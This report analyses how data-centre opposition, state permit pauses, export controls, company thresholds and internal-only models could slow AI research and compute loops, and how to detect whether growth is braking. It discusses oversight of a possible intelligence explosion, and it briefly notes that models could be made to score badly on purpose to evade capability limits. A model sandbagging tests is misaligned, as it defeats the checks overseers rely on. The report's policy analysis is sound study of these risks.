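Expensive chips and scarce ideas slow AI whether or not anyone intends it. Voters, governments and companies can also slow it on purpose, and in 2026 many of them tried. How well their reactions slow a loop depends on what triggers them, how long they take and which link of the loop they act on. For example, a ban on new data centres doesn't stop researchers from improving the software in existing ones.

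Delay matters most in the research loop, because progress could speed up while an institution is still deciding what to do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research. If the returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The table shows how much progress would occur before a brake took effect, calculated with Jones's equation, and how much a laboratory's compute would grow in that time if it increased three- to fourfold a year.

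| Time until the brake acts | Growth in the laboratory's compute | Research progress, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2 to 3% | 0.02 |
| 6 months | 1.7- to 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 3- to 4-fold | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 5- to 8-fold | 3.8 |

If a response took 18 months to work instead of six, more than six times as much progress would happen before it took effect. Job losses would probably build up more slowly, so unemployment insurance and interest-rate cuts have a better chance of working in time.

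### Voters against data centres

Opponents of data centres worry about electricity, water, noise and land, so they react to construction, whatever the AI inside can do. The number of active opposition groups in the United States grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Local governments passed 173 moratoriums (temporary bans) in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026).

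On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They supported restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of the power of a one-gigawatt site. But each vote binds only the town that held it, and developers can often build elsewhere.

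Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, it blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Many of these projects were only delayed. At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the projects in both quarters total about 5 gigawatts, or more if the reported values exclude chips.

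The research firm SemiAnalysis checked project by project how local moratoriums affect planned data centers. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that about 21 gigawatts were planned in areas with moratoriums, but only 2.3 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027, were likely to be delayed. Most of the other projects in those areas already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until after the ban expired.

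SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors, and others have been more pessimistic. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). But Sightline also blamed shortages of power and equipment, so its figure doesn't isolate the effect of opposition.

### When a whole state stops issuing permits

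Developers can't avoid a statewide pause by moving to the next town. New York became the first state to impose one on 14 July, although it had almost no data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). The order stops environmental permits for one year at sites that can use 50 megawatts or more. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters, but SemiAnalysis put the delayed capacity at just under 1 gigawatt.

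Texas matters much more, because it accounts for almost 30 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028. On 21 September, six weeks before an election, Governor Greg Abbott extended an earlier pause to cover environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). Regulators still took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium, according to a count cited in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026).

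Texas Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. But the state resumed environmental permits for data centers on 17 November, eight weeks after stopping them (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Hinojosa could stop them again after she takes office in January. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want pauses (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

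These elections came too late to affect most of the capacity due in 2027. In the 20 leading states, about three quarters of it was already under construction, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. They expect the United States to add 62 gigawatts in 2028, and builders haven't started on most of that. If a new pause delayed every Texas project by eight months, roughly the time from September to the end of the next legislative session, about 12 gigawatts would slip from 2028 into 2029. The country would still add 50 gigawatts in 2028, more than in 2027.

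Opposition has therefore delayed some sites without slowing the overall growth of compute. It could do more if several large states paused at once. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that about 30 gigawatts planned for 2028 were in states where a candidate who wanted a pause might win. They were less concerned about candidates who wanted only conditions, such as making developers pay for grid upgrades, because developers can meet these and keep building. Conditions still make each gigawatt more expensive, which lowers the gain of the compute loop a little.

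### Government control of model releases

In the fastest intervention of 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order effectively shut down both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Officials believed that findings by Amazon showed a threat to national security, and one told Politico that they had first spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, according to the privacy association IAPP. No government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, according to Lawfare.

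Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press reported, and both models returned on 1 July. Anthropic presumably lost sales during those 19 days, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included the shutdown. The order also affected the research loop, because Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until Commerce exempted them. Any harm to research was too small to show in METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

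An executive order from the same month sets up voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and rules out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the Commerce order imposed the kind of mandatory approval that the executive order had ruled out. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations.

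Waiting 30 days delays a model's revenue, but its developer can use the model for research in the meantime. How much revenue the developer loses also depends on whether competitors wait. On OpenRouter, where a leading model's share of revenue halves in twelve weeks, a company that waited 30 days alone would start with a share about 22 percent smaller. If all companies waited equally long, none would fall behind. Stratfor warns that American restrictions could help Chinese competitors, which wouldn't have to wait.

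### Bans, pauses and international rules

A law against AI that improves itself would act directly on the research loop, but Congress hasn't passed one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the bill as a ban on superintelligent systems and their precursors and a pause on advanced AI development. So far, the bill hasn't slowed growth in compute, research or revenue.

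Legislatures also work slowly compared with AI research. Texas holds a regular session only every two years, and the next one runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

International rules are further away. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, it would make as much progress in that year as it previously made in about two. Two weeks before Guterres's call, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and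 China did not sign. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither initiative has slowed any of the loops yet.

### When a company crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research has an advantage over a vote on data centres, because faster research triggers it. The company said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

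If the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, nearly four months passed before Anthropic said so publicly. At twice the earlier pace, those months would bring as much progress as almost eight months did before. By early December there was no public sign that the announcement had slowed Anthropic's research.

A threshold works as a brake only if crossing it forces a company to slow the loop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

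A company that promised to pause alone would lose money by keeping its promise. If it released nothing new for six months while competitors kept improving at the usual rate, its share on OpenRouter would fall by 78 percent. Large customers switch more slowly, so the loss among them would probably be smaller, but the company would still have less money for both chips and safety research. If all the leading companies paused together, each would lose much less, provided they could check that the others had stopped.

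### Keeping a model inside the company

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report from 24 November 2026, describes internal models at both companies that are far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release the strongest of these, and some are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

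Holding a model back from release weakens the compute loop, because the model brings in no revenue from customers. It has much less effect on the research loop, as Tadepalli's formula for software progress roughly illustrates. Suppose a new model makes researchers 20 percent more productive, but the revenue lost by keeping it internal leaves the company with 10 percent less research compute than it would otherwise have. The productivity gain speeds up progress by about 10.5 percent (1.2^0.55), and the reduced compute slows it by about 4.6 percent (0.9^0.45). Research still goes about 5 percent faster than it would without the model.

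The lost revenue would also take months to affect the supply of chips, while researchers could use the model immediately. The chips that would have served customers could be used for experiments instead. A company that relies on revenue could not keep withholding models from customers forever, but one with patient investors might do so for years.

Secrecy also weakens other checks, because voters and legislators can react only to what they know about. An unreleased model could speed up research for months before anyone outside the company noticed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

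### Rivalry, subsidies and military demand

Governments can strengthen the loops as well as weaken them. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to research that Ruddock cites. But ending the exemption would do little to slow the loops. Even if the state's 6.25 percent tax applied to the entire $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site, it would add only $2.4 billion.

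President Trump has sided with the builders, saying that communities that oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, 2026). AI companies' allies also tried to influence the midterms. A network linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races in several states, but Ruddock found that the spending achieved little.

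Military customers can weaken a company's own restrictions. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but other companies have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

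When countries are rivals, a warning about rapid AI progress can lead governments to speed it up. Chan and colleagues suggest that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Evidence that AI research is speeding up might then persuade one government to slow its companies down and another to give its own more money and electricity. If each government expects the other to race, both may race, even if both would prefer a slower pace.

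### Proposals for seeing and steering the research loop

Chan and colleagues, whose paper has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to start by finding out what happens inside the companies. They find that current reporting laws either cover internal research inadequately or don't specify what companies must measure. Under their proposal, companies would have to report much of what Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish, including how they divide their research spending. Companies would also report incidents involving internal systems and explain how they oversee those systems.

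Independent auditors could evaluate models before a company starts using them internally, which release rules don't cover. Auditors might also work inside a company permanently, as American inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Neither measure slows research by itself, but they could shorten the delay before something else does.

The paper also suggests ways to control the pace:

| Proposal | How it could slow the research loop |
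|---|---|
| Require adequate safety measures before a company continues | Longer rounds until the measures are ready |
| Limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period | A speed limit that prevents acceleration |
| Prepare ways to pause specific research workloads in data centres | A quick stop in an emergency |
| Develop tools to verify agreements between companies or countries | Lower risk for anyone who agrees to slow down |

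A limit on capability gains would need tests that companies can't manipulate. Otherwise a company could make its models score badly on purpose, or improve them mainly at skills the tests leave out. The proposal to pause particular workloads would require inspectors to distinguish AI research from ordinary customer use on the same chips.

Preparing these measures before anyone needs them may be the most valuable part of the plan. A government could respond in days if it had already settled what evidence justifies a pause and practised the pause with data-centre operators, whereas starting to draft a law after the acceleration begins could easily take more than a year.

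Such powers are also open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow research at every company except one it favours, so they recommend safeguards on governments' own use of AI, along with emergency plans and better defences against misuse. The June order against Anthropic shows why the worry is realistic. The legal forum Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation about a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

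Cunningham and colleagues add that even if AI became able to do all AI research, regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs. Slow adoption seems unlikely to slow the loop much in a laboratory racing its competitors, so this damping would depend mostly on regulation.

### Signs that institutions are too slow

One of the most useful measurements is the time between a company crossing a threshold and any change in its research. Anthropic's public statement alone came nearly four months after the company had plausibly crossed one. If that delay stayed the same while research sped up, more progress would happen before each successive warning.

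Researchers could compare the share of data-centre capacity planned for 2028 that developers finish in states with pauses and in states without them. If the capacity missing from Texas and Georgia were built in other states or abroad, voters would have moved construction without slowing the compute loop. If the world total fell while chips and finance were readily available, that would show voters had slowed the loop.

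If a laboratory releases fewer models but uses a growing share of its compute for internal research, holding models back is not slowing that research. To see this, governments would need the spending reports that Chan and colleagues propose.

If companies shortened safety testing after a competitor's release, that would suggest competition is weakening their own safeguards. Governments would also be speeding up development if they responded to a rival country's advances with looser rules, larger subsidies or faster permits. A government could test how quickly it can intervene by asking a data-centre operator, without warning, to pause one research workload and recording how long that takes.

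## How can one tell a missing brake from one not yet reached?

AI revenue, the computing power behind it and models' test scores have all grown quickly for years. The same growth would appear whether nothing limited the loops or the limits were still some way off.

On a logistic curve, a quantity that has reached 5 percent of its ceiling is about 5 percent below an exponential that started from the same small value. Hardly any measurement of AI is precise enough to detect that gap. Yet the quantity will reach half its ceiling in about 4.25 times its original doubling time, and its percentage growth rate will by then have halved. If METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days, were at the 5 percent point on such a curve, a brake too weak to detect today would halve their growth rate in about a year and a half.

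*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data reveal a lot about how fast something grows but almost nothing about what will slow it. In the logistic equation the brake tightens gradually, but other brakes may not. In one of the paper's examples, the brake has no effect until the quantity reaches half of its ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 100 and one with a ceiling of 1,000 are then identical up to 50, so no one could tell them apart before that point, even with perfect measurements.

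People who fit an S-curve to early data tend to find that the turning point is about now. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the epidemic reached its actual turning point.

Something similar seems to have happened with AI. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released contradicted the forecast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart still showed exponential growth when it ended with Claude Mythos in May.

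The S-curve fitted the existing data more closely than METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizons themselves, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues' method gives most of the weight to the few newest models, whose horizons are by far the longest. They accepted that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

A curve of AI time horizons can also steepen or flatten because of the scale used, without any change in the brakes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

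### Brakes that other changes hide

If each doubling of software efficiency requires twice as many experiments as the last, but a laboratory's computing power doubles every year, progress looks steady and nobody notices the brake until the laboratory stops buying chips. Tadepalli estimates that growing compute supplied 54 percent of the recent growth in time horizons. If compute had stayed flat and software had improved as before, horizons would double every 285 days instead of every 131.

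Software progress would probably slow as well, since most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from innovations that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2019. The first tests used mainly small models, where memory was not a problem, so the method's value became clear only as models grew. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have discarded it.

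A bottleneck can also go unnoticed until people remove larger ones. *Athanor* (2026) describes four days of research by AI agents on the later stages of model training. The agents spent 3.6 percent of their session time reasoning and 87 percent waiting for jobs to finish, so even instant reasoning would have saved very little time. The same waits would have seemed minor in a laboratory where people wrote all the code.

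A long wait doesn't show that chips are the limit. In *ComputeWise* (2026), eight leading models spent only 52 percent of their chip time on work that the answer needed. An agent that wasted none of it could do nearly twice as much research on the same chips, so research still has some room to grow before chips limit it.

People inside a feedback loop can misjudge its speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers in METR's early trial expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer. Lowering all such estimates wouldn't solve the problem, because companies may also understate AI's effect. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 gave a lower figure for AI's effect on research than the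 private version did. This is a good reason for laboratories to publish the standard measurements that Cunningham and colleagues ask for.

### What the reproduction number measures

The reproduction number in the model by Burtsev offers a way to judge the research loop without relying on the growth curve. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next when this number, *R*, is above one. Its formula is:

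R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is the boost to research productivity from a small gain in AI's research ability, χ (chi) is the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is the increase in the difficulty of finding further improvements. Suppose a small gain could make research 6 percent more productive, half of that boost survives, and the next improvements become 2 percent harder to find. *R* is then 0.5 × 6 / 2, or 1.5, and the gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle.

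The length of the cycle limits how fast this can happen. For an *R* of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the highest possible rate of amplification is:

ln R / cycle length = 0.405 / 0.5 ≈ 0.81 a year

This continuous rate equals 2.25-fold growth a year, or two rounds of 1.5-fold growth. It describes the effect of the original gain, not AI capability as a whole. Halving the length of the cycle would raise the limit to about fivefold a year.

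The actual rate, λ (lambda), may be much lower. It solves the equation below, in which *v* is the current pace of progress and τ (tau) is the length of the cycle:

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

At the starting pace in Burtsev's scenarios, vσ is 0.083, and an *R* of 1.5 gives a λ of 0.04. The loop then amplifies itself by only 4 percent a year, which nobody would notice. If research went 100 times as fast, λ would be 0.66.

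Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A laboratory that triples its budget every year can improve its models very fast with an *R* well below one. To tell whether progress is self-amplifying, researchers would have to estimate the feedback and the rising difficulty of further improvement over several development cycles.

One good measurement of *R* wouldn't settle the question for long. In the Burtsev scenario that starts with an *R* of 1.5, *R* first rises to about 2.1, because more of AI's work survives into the next system. It then drops below one about two thirds of the way to the ceiling. A discovery that raised the ceiling could push *R* up again. Nobody has direct estimates of *a*, χ or σ, so for now this is more a list of things to measure than a diagnosis.

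### Changing one link at a time

Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, but Ho and Whitfill don't think more statistics of this kind will settle the question. Counting papers about language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting staff at AI companies leaves out academics. The choice of model matters even more. If compute for experiments has a weight of two thirds in research and stops growing, only a third of the return remains, so the estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.63 and progress slows instead of accelerating.

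Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. No laboratory appears to have published such a trial with its own staff. Such trials are easier to run with AI agents. In *RSIGym* (2026), an agent draws on a fixed budget for data, training runs and tests, and the experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. But small experiments can't show whether an idea works at the largest scale, because that takes a training run of that size.

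*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested what happens when compute is fixed and the researcher improves. It gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same kinds of research problem, with one H100 chip and 40 hours of computing. The models and experts only designed and interpreted experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

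That ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the models' final scores, ignoring how quickly they got there, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Someone could use the same experiments to argue that AI research is taking off or that it is improving steadily. The two results are compatible if newer models find the early gains much sooner and then run into diminishing returns.

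Jaffe and Sherburn also tried replacing experiments with thought by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, which raised the total cost by 53 percent. The model then needed 1.38 times less computing, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect. None of the 540 solutions they classified contained a component new to the literature. If progress on fixed chips eventually depends on new ideas, these tests have not reached that stage.

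The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips, gives a longer record. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs, AI agents were better value than people only on budgets below a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000. If the labour cost per percent rises from record to record, the increase will show how quickly ideas are running out. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, warns that the contest can't capture innovations that matter only at larger scale.

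### Growing teams and sudden shortages

Some recent experiments closely resemble Trammell's proposed test of parallel research. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, had up to 100 agents work for 12 hours on problems such as making chip software run faster. When the agents worked alone and the researchers kept the best result, 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 percent of the gain from 100. When the agents worked as one team, 100 did worse than 64 on all four tasks the researchers tried at that size.

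Much of the apparent limit in those two results, where adding agents seemed to have nearly stopped helping, came from how the researchers had organised the agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent, and their average lead over agents working alone grew from 10 percent with ten agents to 27 percent with 100.

Better organisation delays this brake without removing it. In the statistical model that Wang and colleagues use, the benefit of choosing the best of *N* attempts grows with the square root of the logarithm of *N*. Going from 100 teams to 10,000 would raise that benefit by only about 41 percent.

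Other experiments have found plateaus. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, but no better at improving a small language model. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents usually stopped making much progress after about nine hours, apparently because they lost track of their earlier work. A model with a better memory might keep going, so the plateau may reflect a limit of the agents rather than of the research. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for how performance rises with more agents and more time, but the formula assumes diminishing returns, so a good fit doesn't test whether they occur.

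A sudden compute shortage could provide a test at the largest laboratories, where outsiders can't run experiments. If a laboratory unexpectedly lost four fifths of its research compute but kept its staff, the weight of 0.45 that Tadepalli gives to compute implies that software progress would fall to about half its previous pace. If progress were strictly proportional to the number of experiments, it would fall to a fifth. The shortage would have to last at least one development cycle, because a laboratory can keep making progress for a while using results it already has.

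### How past predictions turned out

According to Ge and colleagues, many researchers believed that AI capabilities were levelling off before reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Those researchers may have been partly right. When Ge and colleagues separate the basic language model from the ability to reason, gains from the language model pass their turning point in November 2024. Training models to reason started a new curve. Ge and colleagues also prove that S-curves multiplied together can look exponential until the last one bends.

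The two-part model diverges from METR's exponential only from about July 2026, two months after METR's chart ended, so the chart has no data that could test the model. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October counts against an early plateau, though the finding uses a different scale.

Predictions of a data shortage are harder to judge. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress past 2028, and that date hasn't arrived. Developers have already found a way around the shortage in mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from its own attempts because a computer can check them. In biology, where checking an answer may require a slow, expensive experiment, the shortage could still slow progress. One reader who commented on an Epoch AI article thought that every apparent slowdown in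 the past five years had ended with a new method of this sort, but that many of these methods were now approaching diminishing returns.

Forecasters in other fields have often predicted too early that growth would level off. Sandberg and colleagues describe decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, even as it kept rising. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid infections worldwide; the actual number passed ten times that within about a year. But growth does sometimes stop where an engineer would expect. Astral Codex Ten notes that the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody wanted to pay for a better one.

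Predictions of runaway AI have a shorter record than predictions of early brakes, so the people who predicted brakes have had more chances to be wrong. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the century, but none did. The best-known recent forecasts are not yet due. Whitfill and Wu cite two influential essays by former OpenAI researchers: *AI 2027*, which projects superintelligence through self-improvement in 2027, and *Situational Awareness*, which projects it by the end of the decade.

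### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Every exponential in nature and industry has ended, so one could reasonably ask anyone who expects AI to be different to explain why. But we can't infer from this when AI will level off or how capable it will be by then. A brake that took hold only after AI had far surpassed people at every kind of research would be of little use.

Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either explain what will cause it and when, or accept that a trend nobody understands will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By this rule, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a t / (T + t) chance of ending in the next *t* years. Rapid AI progress has lasted seven years, since 2019, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2 / (7 + 2), or 22 percent.

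The answer depends on which start date one uses for the trend. If one counts from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, the chance is nearly one half. The rule also supports only the forecast that growth will continue at the same rate. Anyone who expects the rate to rise is predicting a change in the trend too, and needs evidence that the feedback is outpacing the rising difficulty.

Chan and colleagues accept that the evidence is thin. They found no direct evidence on how far slow steps such as three-month training runs limit progress, and no data on which research tasks will resist automation. But they argue that an intelligence explosion could move faster than lawmakers, so governments that wait for proof may get it too late to act on it.

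How much proof is enough depends on the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that runaway progress would do $100 billion of damage that a precaution could prevent. Reporting rules that cost $1 billion are worth having if the chance of a runaway is above 1 percent, while a pause that costs $50 billion is worth it only if the chance is above 50 percent. Someone who expects the brakes to work can therefore still support the reporting rules.

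This reasoning becomes less helpful when the possible damage includes human extinction, because almost any precaution then seems worth taking. A precaution still has to work, and it may create dangers of its own, such as letting a government slow every company except the one it favours. Severe consequences of being wrong can justify preparing for a runaway, but they don't make one more likely.
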